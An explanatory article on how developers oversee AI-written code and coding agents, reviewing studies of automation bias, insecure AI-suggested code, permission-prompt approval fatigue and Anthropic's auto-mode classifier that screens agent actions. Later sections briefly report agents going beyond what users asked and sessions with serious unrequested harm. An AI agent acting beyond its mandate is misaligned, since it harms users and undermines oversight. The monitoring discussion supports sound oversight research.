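# Human oversight of AI-written code: flagging, commenting and calibrated trust

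## What does it mean to oversee code that an AI wrote?

Overseeing AI-written code means deciding whether to use code from a language model as it is, use it after changes, or leave it out. AI tools now write much of the code that developers ship, and a person is usually still responsible for the result. That person is often the developer who asked for the code, but sometimes it is a colleague who first sees it days later.

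Code has an advantage over most other machine-written text because anyone can run it and see what it does. But a run only tests the inputs someone thought to try. A function can give the right answer on every example the developer has and the wrong one on an unusual record in real use. Programmers call such an input an edge case, and code can look tidy and still fail on one.

A company moving customer records out of an old spreadsheet, where clerks typed birth dates in the form 14/05/87, might need a function that turns this text into proper dates. An AI tool could plausibly write a single line of Python that parses the text using the standard library and the pattern "day, month, two-digit year". The line works for 14/05/87 and 02/11/99, but it turns 14/05/62 into 14 May 2062, because Python's library reads the years 69 to 99 as the 1900s and 00 to 68 as the 2000s. Every customer born between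 1900 and 1968 gets a birth date a century too late, and the code raises no error.

### Three ways the line can arrive

A line of AI-written code might first appear as a completion, a short piece of code that the tool proposes in the editor while the developer types. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, shows completions as dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor. According to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, the developer can press Tab to accept the text, press Escape to dismiss it, accept only the next word or line, or keep typing. This decision can take only a second. Developers usually edit a completion after accepting it, since it is then ordinary code.

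Checking tends to come afterwards too. In a Microsoft practice exercise for newcomers, the learner accepts the code for a function that adds up a list of numbers and should return 0 for an empty list, then runs it on three inputs, including an empty list. This works because whoever wrote the exercise had already thought of the edge case. The equivalent for the date function would be a test with a customer born in 1962, but nobody has told the developer to try one.

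A coding agent is an AI system that plans a task, edits files and runs commands with little step-by-step direction. A person can oversee its work at different points. One is the permission prompt, a request for approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and up to four answers. The developer can say yes, say yes and stop further prompts for that command, say yes and switch to a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews actions instead of the developer, or say no.

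The developer can also attach a comment to a yes or no. The model receives a comment on a yes only after the action has run, so the comment can influence only what the agent does next. A comment on a no goes to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the agent continues working. A no without a comment normally stops the agent's turn.

Suppose the agent has written the date function and some tests, and asks permission to run them. The developer says yes, and the tests pass because the agent wrote them with birthdays from 1987 and 1999. The developer approved only the running of a command, and was not prompted to consider whether the tests were any good.

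The other moment comes after the agent has edited a file, when the developer can look at a diff, a display of the lines that a change adds and removes. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* covers the options in the code editor VS Code. Depending on the setup, the developer can keep or undo each change, or select some lines and write a comment for the agent to act on. A few details are easy to miss:

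- Edits that still await review are already saved to disk, so the program runs with the unreviewed line in it.
- The list of pending edits covers only changes made with supported editing tools. If the agent changed a file through a terminal command or a script, that file won't be on the list.
- Restoring a checkpoint, a snapshot of the affected files from before a request, brings back the files and the conversation. It does not reverse commands that have finished, deployments, or changes to outside services.

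The last of these could cause problems in the date example. If the agent has already imported the spreadsheet, undoing the bad line won't remove the 2062 birth dates from the customer database.

Finally, the line can arrive inside a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before it joins the shared codebase. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes an agent that opens the pull request, pushes its changes and requests a review. The reviewer can comment, or copy the branch and fix the code by hand. Since August 2025 the agent has acted on a comment only when somebody with write access mentions @copilot in it, so people can discuss the code without triggering new edits. GitHub also calls for another reviewer's approval before the merge, and by default it doesn't run automated workflows on the agent's changes until a person approves them. The reviewer may see the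 date function as one line among several hundred, without ever having seen the spreadsheet.

The user may also be able to flag the output, which means reporting it to the tool's maker as bad. Claude Code has a command for this, /feedback. Anthropic keeps the session transcripts that users share through it for five years, whereas its pop-up survey on how a session is going records only a rating. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that reported feedback may also end up as training data for later models. Flagging doesn't fix the developer's own project, though, where the function still gets 1962 wrong. To fix that, the developer needs an edit or a comment that says what should be different, such as "customers in this file go back to 1930, so 30 and above means the 1900s".

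### Automation bias and its two errors

If this remark about 1930 were already two lines above the cursor and the developer pressed Tab anyway, researchers would suspect automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The idea is older than language models. Much of the early work concerned aircraft cockpits, which is where the distinction between two kinds of error comes from.

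In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka defines a commission error as following an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or even despite contrary evidence. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it.

One of her experiments illustrates both definitions. Students did a simulated flying task in which they had to watch a set of gauges, and some of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. A student made a commission error by following a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and an omission error by doing nothing when a gauge moved into its red zone and the aid didn't announce it. Because people also miss gauge changes without an aid, a second group did the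 same task without one. Out of six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. The case for calling omission a bias depends on that difference, since a count of misses alone would show only that people get distracted.

Pressing Tab to accept the date line despite the remark about 1930 may be a commission error, but the same developer might also have accepted the line without scrutiny if a colleague had written it. An omission error could occur when an agent finishes with the accurate summary "Added date parsing, all tests pass". A developer writing the function by hand might have stopped at the two-digit year and wondered which century it belonged to, but may never consider that question when reading the summary.

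I think omission errors are harder to design against than commission errors, because a commission error at least involves something on the screen that a warning could point to.

An omission leaves nothing to highlight. Machines that use an aid can also make the same pair of errors. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, apply the terms to language models that audit code when given another program's notes.

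### Trust is not the same as reliance

Automation bias is depending too much on a tool, but people can also depend on one too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse", and researchers still use these terms. Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

They trace many of those false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the problem is. Suppose 2 in every 100 functions have a date bug, and an automatic reviewer flags 90% of the bad functions and 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 functions, it flags 18 bad ones and 98 good ones, so fewer than one warning in six is real. A developer might understandably stop reading the warnings after a week, and would then miss the 18 functions that do have the bug.

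Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "automation abuse" for when designers and managers automate whatever they can without considering how people will then perform. The human's job becomes a by-product, consisting of whatever tasks were not automated. This might describe the job of a developer who spends the afternoon answering permission prompts.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from behaviour such as reliance, misuse and disuse. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. People's beliefs about a tool shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes their intention to rely on it. They act on the intention only if circumstances allow, and workload, lack of time or their confidence in their own skill can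 prevent it.

A developer who distrusts an AI coding tool may still accept a function it wrote because a release is due that day. Another may trust the tool completely but test the function anyway because the team requires it. Records of which suggestions developers accepted therefore show when they relied on the tool, but are weak evidence of whether they trusted it.

Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, meaning how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the tool's capabilities (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) leads to disuse.

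### Why not just check everything?

Distrust can sound like the safe mistake, but it costs time, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let p be the probability that a suggestion is right, d the share of errors that a check would find, and B the minutes that a missed bug costs later on. A developer who skips the check loses (1 − p) × B minutes on average. A developer who spends c minutes checking loses those c minutes, plus (1 − p) × (1 − d) × B for the bugs that slip through. Checking pays when

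c < (1 − p) × d × B

The right-hand side is the most that a check can be worth. In practice it is worth somewhat less, since a bug caught early still takes time to fix and a check will sometimes condemn good code. With d = 0.8 and B = 120, the limit is 4.8 minutes at p = 0.95 and about 1 minute at p = 0.99. Other values of B change the picture a lot:

| Chance that the suggestion is right | Bug costs 10 minutes | Bug costs 2 hours | Bug costs a 40-hour week |
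| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1.6 min | 19.2 min | 384 min |
| 0.95 | 0.4 min | 4.8 min | 96 min |
| 0.99 | 0.08 min | 0.96 min | 19.2 min |

The date bug might take two hours to fix if a tester notices a customer born in 2062. If the wrong ages have already been used in a few thousand insurance quotes, fixing it will probably take more than a week. When a mistake could take that long to fix, even a suggestion with a 99% chance of being right is worth fifteen minutes of review.

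Suppose there are 100 suggestions, each check takes three minutes, and each bug takes up two hours. Half of the suggestions are routine code with p = 0.99. The other half involve things like dates and currencies, with p = 0.91, so the average is 0.95. Checking all 100 takes 300 minutes and saves 480, a net gain of 180. Checking only the riskier half takes 150 minutes and saves 432, a net gain of 282. The net gain is higher because checking the routine half takes 150 minutes and saves only 48.

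A developer who correctly believes that a tool is right 95% of the time can't find the better policy from that average alone. The developer's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. Trust has functional specificity when it differs between the parts of a system or the jobs it does, and temporal specificity when it follows changes across moments or situations. Calibrated trust in this fuller sense rises and falls with the tool's reliability on the case at hand, so the developer can use it to decide where to spend the three minutes.

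However, the developer rarely knows p. Ghost text looks the same whether the code is right or wrong. Experience with the tool helps a bit, but the date bug may take months to surface, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. A tool could display its own probability, but this would help only if the model's stated probabilities matched how often its code turned out right.

The developer also doesn't know d, which depends as much on the kind of check as on the time spent. A developer who doesn't know Python's rule for two-digit years can reread the date line ten times without noticing the bug, but running the code once with 14/05/62 exposes it in seconds.

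## Do developers accept wrong suggestions because an AI made them?

A developer who presses Tab on the faulty date line might also have accepted it from a colleague or written it unaided, so the mistake alone doesn't show automation bias. Two kinds of experiment could show whether the AI made the difference. Researchers could give two groups the same wrong code, tell one group that an AI wrote it and the other that a person did, and compare how many in each group accept it. Or they could compare errors made with and without the AI, as Skitka did for the automated aid in her simulated flying task.

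Developers clearly accept wrong code from AI tools, but the evidence that they accept it because an AI made it is much weaker. None of the studies below changes whether code is labelled as AI-written and then measures how many bugs developers miss. The closest one changed the label but recorded only opinions of the code, and the AI label did not improve them. Several other studies compare people with and without an aid, and their results conflict.

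### The same code under two labels

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code. Three contained a total of eight planted bugs. The note above each piece stated either that AI had helped generate the code or that no AI had been used, and engineers saw one of the two statements at random. The page also showed a fictional author, whose job title was either Level 1 (junior) or Principal.

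If developers defer to AI, the AI label should have raised the code's ratings. Across the three buggy pieces, it changed them by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The engineers didn't leave noticeably more or fewer comments either. Job title did affect the ratings, and identical code scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher under a Principal's name, so the experiment could detect the effect of a label.

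This falls short of a test of automation bias. Butler and colleagues don't report how many of the planted bugs the engineers caught, and two groups can rate code similarly even if one misses more bugs. Both versions of the sentence also presented a human as the author, so the study compared code attributed to a person who used AI with code attributed to a person who didn't. Some engineers may not have noticed the sentence. Of the 238 written remarks on AI-labelled code, 28 mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest.

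Butler and colleagues set out to test earlier experiments that had found suspicion of AI rather than deference. Huang and colleagues found in 2020 that engineers rejected patches more often when they were labeled as machine-written. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, and that the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of reviewers said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones.

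All of this concerns code that someone else submitted for review. A developer who has just asked an assistant for a function is in a different position, because they chose the tool and want to get on with the work.

### With the assistant and without it

In the best-known comparison of people with and without an AI assistant, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of programming tasks that involved security. They randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant built on Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, and the other 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web.

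In one task, participants had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder /safedir. The assistant often suggested code that only checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". A path such as /safedir/../salaries.txt passes that check, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the function opens a file outside /safedir. Like the date line, this code works on every ordinary input.

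| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but the percentages are based on very few people. In the signing task, they represent 1 person out of 33 and 3 out of 14. Some simple comparisons were statistically significant, including the one for insecure encryption (p = 0.017). But once Perry and colleagues controlled for security training, student status and years of programming, none of the five group differences passed the stricter threshold they had set because they were running several tests. For all the tasks together, p was 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The study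 suggests that the assistant does harm, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

Participants' beliefs about their code bear more directly on automation bias. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Even among those whose encryption code was insecure, average agreement that they had solved the task securely was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. The assistant gave one participant code for signing messages that worked but wasn't secure. The participant wrote tests of whether it worked and submitted it when they passed.

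Even so, the experiment can't separate deference to an AI from other effects of having one. People without the assistant had to look things up, and Perry and colleagues suggest that some of them learned about the folder problem by doing so. The assistant may have caused harm by replacing those searches. A student might also have felt just as sure of the same code if it had been copied from a textbook.

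Other experiments have found smaller or contrary effects. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write C code and found that an assistant increased critical security bugs by less than 10%. In a study of 25 people, Asare and colleagues found that Copilot improved security on the more complex problem and made no significant difference on the simpler one.

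Mousavi and colleagues then ran a study with 44 professional developers. Each developer did one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the harder program to run, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

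Nobody in either condition wrote a fully secure solution. In the connection task, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it chose an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify one. None of the 44 checked that the server's name matched its certificate, a step that stops an attacker from posing as the server. Perry's finding on confidence did not clearly recur. Across both tasks, developers admitted that their code was insecure in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it. The difference is in the same direction as Perry's result, but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect.

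By Skitka's standard, these developers showed no automation bias, because they missed nearly everything with or without Copilot. But a task that almost all developers fail unaided is a poor test for that bias, because an assistant can hardly make their results worse.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) comes closer to Skitka's design, although it studied tutoring rather than code. Tutors and members of the public made decisions about teaching, some with AI suggestions and some without. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who saw none. When the AI gave only its answer, with no reasons or highlighting, tutors answered 66% of these questions wrongly and the public 76%.

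Wrong advice from an AI can therefore cause errors that people would not have made alone. This design does not show whether the same advice from a respected colleague would have misled them as often.

### A human partner or Copilot

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) compared a human source with an AI one. At Saarland University in Germany, 19 computer science students worked on missing functions in a small password manager. Twelve worked in six pairs without AI, and the other seven each worked with Copilot while thinking aloud.

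The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each starting when somebody needed or offered a piece of knowledge, and classified how each episode ended. In an "assimilation" ending, the person understood what the partner or the tool had contributed. In a "trust" ending, the person accepted it without fully understanding it, for example by reasoning, "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." Trust endings were more than twice as common with Copilot as between humans.

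In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, who led the team, attributes this to complacency, saying that people assume the AI's output is probably good enough. He may be right, but there is also a simpler possible explanation. The version of Copilot that the students used proposed code but could not easily hold a conversation. Students could ask a human partner to explain an idea they didn't follow, but when they didn't follow Copilot's code, they had to work it out alone or move on.

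The numbers are also less reliable than they look, because the 336 episodes came from only 13 sessions and the statistical tests treated the episodes as independent. One or two very trusting students could account for much of the difference. The researchers didn't record whether the accepted code was wrong, so a student who said "fine with me" to a database query may have taken a risk without making an error.

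### What developers do and report in ordinary work

Studies of everyday programming show how often developers accept AI-suggested code without much checking. They provide little evidence about why, because they have no comparison group working without the AI and no comparison with code suggested by a human.

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 students and professionals work on their own projects for an hour each. They split the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as reading, editing or writing a prompt, and judged whether each one showed a cognitive bias. They found at least one bias in 56.4% of the 808 actions that involved a language model. Their totals imply a rate of about 44% for the other actions.

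These percentages cover 15 families of bias, most of which have little to do with deference to machines. Zhou and colleagues place automation bias in a family they call "suggester preference", which they found in 102 of the 808 actions, or about one in eight. A preference for quick results over lasting ones was more common, appearing in 156 actions.

One developer building a dashboard said he "did not want to deal with HTML". He pasted in ChatGPT's solution without reviewing it, and when it failed he did the same with another AI tool. Zhou and colleagues classed this as suggester preference, but he could just as well have been avoiding a chore. Telling the two apart meant inferring developers' motives.

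How often developers undid their actions gives a rough check on the researchers' classification. If the biased actions were worse decisions, developers should have had to undo a larger share of them. They undid 29.8% of the biased actions that involved a language model, and 29.5% of all actions that involved one, so the "biased" label barely predicted whether an action would be undone.

Self-reports suggest that careful reading is uncommon. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software developers. A quarter said they read every line of AI-generated code thoroughly before running it. Another 44.8% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

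That last figure is less alarming than it sounds because it records only whether something has ever happened. A developer caught out once in two years counts the same as one caught out every day. A survey about code from colleagues might well get a similar answer. A more informative finding is that people who reported reading more carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs (a correlation of −0.53). Latif and colleagues warn that this could partly reflect general conscientiousness, because each person supplied both answers.

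Developers also throw away much of what they accept. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), Sabouri and colleagues found in *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development* (2025) that developers accept AI output easily at first but eventually keep only 52% of the suggestions. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much lower discard rate from Sahoo and colleagues, who found that developers later deleted 18% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%.

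Sergeyuk and colleagues compared two years of editor logs from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who didn't. The AI users wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more.

Developers delete AI suggestions for several reasons. Some suggestions were wrong and accepted too quickly, but developers also change their minds about the design, or accept a rough draft intending to rework it. Counting deletions also misses the bugs that matter most, like the date line, which can stay in the code for months because nobody has noticed them.

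### Developers can misjudge what the tool does for them

People decide how much to check partly by how helpful they think the tool has been. One experiment suggests that this impression can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

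The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown may be out of date. METR (2026) gives it a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. In August 2025, METR started a new experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part again, and AI appeared to cut their time by 18%. The estimated saving for 47 new developers was 4%, and both groups' confidence intervals included zero.

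METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One told METR he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but can't say by how much.

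Results from other settings vary too. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of productivity. The gain was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments and almost zero (0.01) in studies of open-source projects.

The more lasting lesson of the 2025 trial is that experienced developers misjudged whether the tool had saved them time, even on work they had just finished. The trial didn't measure how much wrong code they accepted. But elapsed time is easier to notice than a hidden bug, so developers may be no better at judging how often the tool is right.

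### Hurry, sensible shortcuts or lack of knowledge

Several ordinary reasons could explain why developers accept wrong code, without any special deference to AI. One is time pressure, but two of the studies suggest that developers accept code too readily even without it. Welter and colleagues told the students that they didn't have to finish, and those with Copilot still accepted a good deal on trust. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, developers had two hours for two tasks. The average completion times for the two tasks add up to 49 minutes for developers who used Copilot on the harder task and 76 minutes for those who used it on the easier one. One developer asked Copilot to review the finished Gmail code for security, received several recommendations, and ended the task without acting on them.

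Real deadlines could still lead developers to accept more wrong suggestions. None of these experiments put some developers under time pressure and not others, so they can't show how much difference it makes.

Skipping checks can also be sensible when a missed bug has minor consequences, and in a laboratory it has almost none for the participant. Perry's participants each received a $30 gift card and Mousavi's each received 100 Australian dollars, and no real customer would ever depend on their code. It may have been rational for them to accept any code that ran and finish early.

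Perry's finding on confidence doesn't fit that explanation well, though. Someone who knowingly skips a check should be no more confident that the code is secure. But participants with the assistant were more confident than those without it, which looks more like misplaced trust than a calculated risk.

The experiment best suited to testing the idea of sensible shortcuts involved data labelling, not programming. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested labels, and varied both the effort of making corrections and the pay for accuracy. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors if corrections took extra work or if they held more favourable views of AI.

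If people weigh effort against reward, they should let more errors through when correcting them takes more work, and they did. They should also check more carefully when accuracy earns them money, but performance pay made no meaningful difference. This trade-off therefore explains only part of their behavior.

The effect of attitudes is harder to interpret. People who like AI may defer to it too much, or they may simply believe, mistakenly, that it is right more often, which would make skipping a check reasonable from their point of view. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random. The reported differences are between easy and laborious corrections, and between people with different views of AI, so they don't show whether people would have corrected a human's wrong labels more often.

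Lack of knowledge probably explains a good part of the security results. Across all tasks in Perry's data, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, as did never having taken a security class. In the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 7% for those with experience, but in the signing task the two groups copied at about the same rate. One participant, who described being very weak at JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did". That can be a fair assumption for a beginner, even though it turned out badly here.

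Experience may help, but only after many years. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, about one in ten developers with up to seven years of programming said they read every line thoroughly, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though. The tutors in *AI Knows Best?* were still wrong on most of the questions where the AI's bare answer was wrong.

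Developers may also accept insecure code because they don't think to ask about security. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, although the instructions said that security would count. The researchers later went back to 38 of the saved Copilot conversations and added one request, to review the code and improve it according to good security practice. Copilot then fixed 13 of the 14 cases with an insecure or unspecified encryption standard, and 42% of the cases with no check on the server's name. It helped much less with the Gmail task, where it didn't mention several security holes.

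In the connection task, a developer with little security knowledge could have got much of the missing protection by typing one more sentence asking the AI about security. The developers who worked without AI could search the web, but they left the same vulnerabilities, so forgetting to ask about security seems to be a habit developers had before they used the tool.

Developers may also accept code they doubt because they have already paid for it. Latif and colleagues observed one developer who accepted output because it had already cost tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge. The developer planned to fix any bugs later.

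## Do people read what they approve when an agent asks permission?

People often don't read what they approve, or they read it without noticing what matters. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command that appeared among an agent's routine requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that figure is weaker evidence than it looks because most requests are probably harmless.

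### What a prompt shows, and how often

In Manual mode, Claude Code's permission prompts also cover most actions that reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The developer has to judge each action before it happens, and some effects will never appear in the code. For example, a diff won't show that the agent read a file of passwords.

Suppose the agent that wrote the date function asks to run `python3 import_customers.py`. The developer can approve it in a second. To know what the command will do, they would have to open the script, check whether it writes to the live customer database or a copy, and notice that every birth date goes through the faulty line.

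*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that agents show diffs for file edits and outlines for plans, but most approval prompts in working products are a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect played a part in 31 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

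Frequent prompts make approval a habit. Each time a developer approves a test run or a directory listing and nothing goes wrong, reading the prompt has brought no benefit, and after fifty such approvals the developer may say yes before reading the whole command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Some of this haste is reasonable. If one prompt in a thousand would cause damage that takes a 40-hour week to repair, and checking would catch 80% of those prompts, each check saves just under two minutes on average. Reading the command takes much less time than that, but opening every script would take more.

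### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of whether people read what they approve. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

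Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that stands in for the user in Claude Code's "auto mode". It blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also states how many commands only one side stopped, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
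| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, blocking a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have raised detection only slightly, from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had been equally likely to refuse any of the commands, so the ones that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

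Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared, and people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

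Fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests, not understood the command, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

That last possibility is the experiment's main weakness, since the testers worked outside their own codebases and had no files to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands, because the article calls them "professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in a chart caption.

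Anthropic doesn't list the commands or report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless ones in the experiment, which matters because an approver that refuses everything would score 100%. In March 2026, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

The company also had a reason to want this result. It published the figures on 7 August and made auto mode the default on several plans a week later. Willison (2026), an independent developer, responded the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate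 claims about hidden malicious instructions, though not of the tester experiment.

Anthropic had been more cautious in March. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment is consistent with this, because it compares the classifier with a typical paid tester, not with a careful engineer working on their own system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

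The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm.

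### Nearly every prompt gets a yes, but many plans don't

The 97% approval rate can't show whether users click through reflexively. Anthropic treats it as a sign that many do, and they may well, but a developer who reads every request could have the same rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which one is dangerous and 29 are harmless but not what the developer wanted. A developer who reads everything refuses all 30 and so approves 97%. Another developer who approves the dangerous request and refuses 30 harmless ones has the same approval rate.

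Dangerous requests may well be about this rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. Those actions are a different set from the ones Claude Code asks permission for, and an irreversible action need not be dangerous. Still, if 0.8% of requests were for irreversible actions, a user who refused only those would approve more than 99% of requests.

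The 97% also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover anything run through Python or another interpreter, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed.

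Claude Code's users do, however, reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply approve everything they see. Plans arrive less often than commands and describe the work in terms of what the developer asked for. A developer can see that a plan changes the wrong part of the program even without knowing what any shell command does.

The gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands still doesn't measure how closely people read. A plan is a draft, and rejecting it may just be the normal way to ask for a better one. A plan also contains more to disagree with. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands need changes, users who read everything carefully would reject them at those same rates.

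A survey suggests that developers watch more for an agent going in the wrong direction than for danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command, although such commands are presumably rarer.

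### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues asked the same developers how closely they read code and how closely they read permission prompts. For the prompts, they listed seven types of action, such as reading secrets, running destructive commands and accessing the internet, and asked how often the developers approved each without close review.

Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 65 of the other 97 developers (67%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

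"At least one of seven" is an easy threshold to meet, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be sensible. The shares for single types were smaller, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet and outside services. Still, efficiency doesn't easily explain why about one in five developers often let an agent read such files without a close look.

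Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more incidents and approved more requests. The survey can't show whether the awareness or the lax approval came first, and some developers may have learned about incidents by having one themselves.

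Developers who inspected diffs when reviewing code reported reviewing four types of action more closely, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Alternatively, people who open diffs may be more careful in general.

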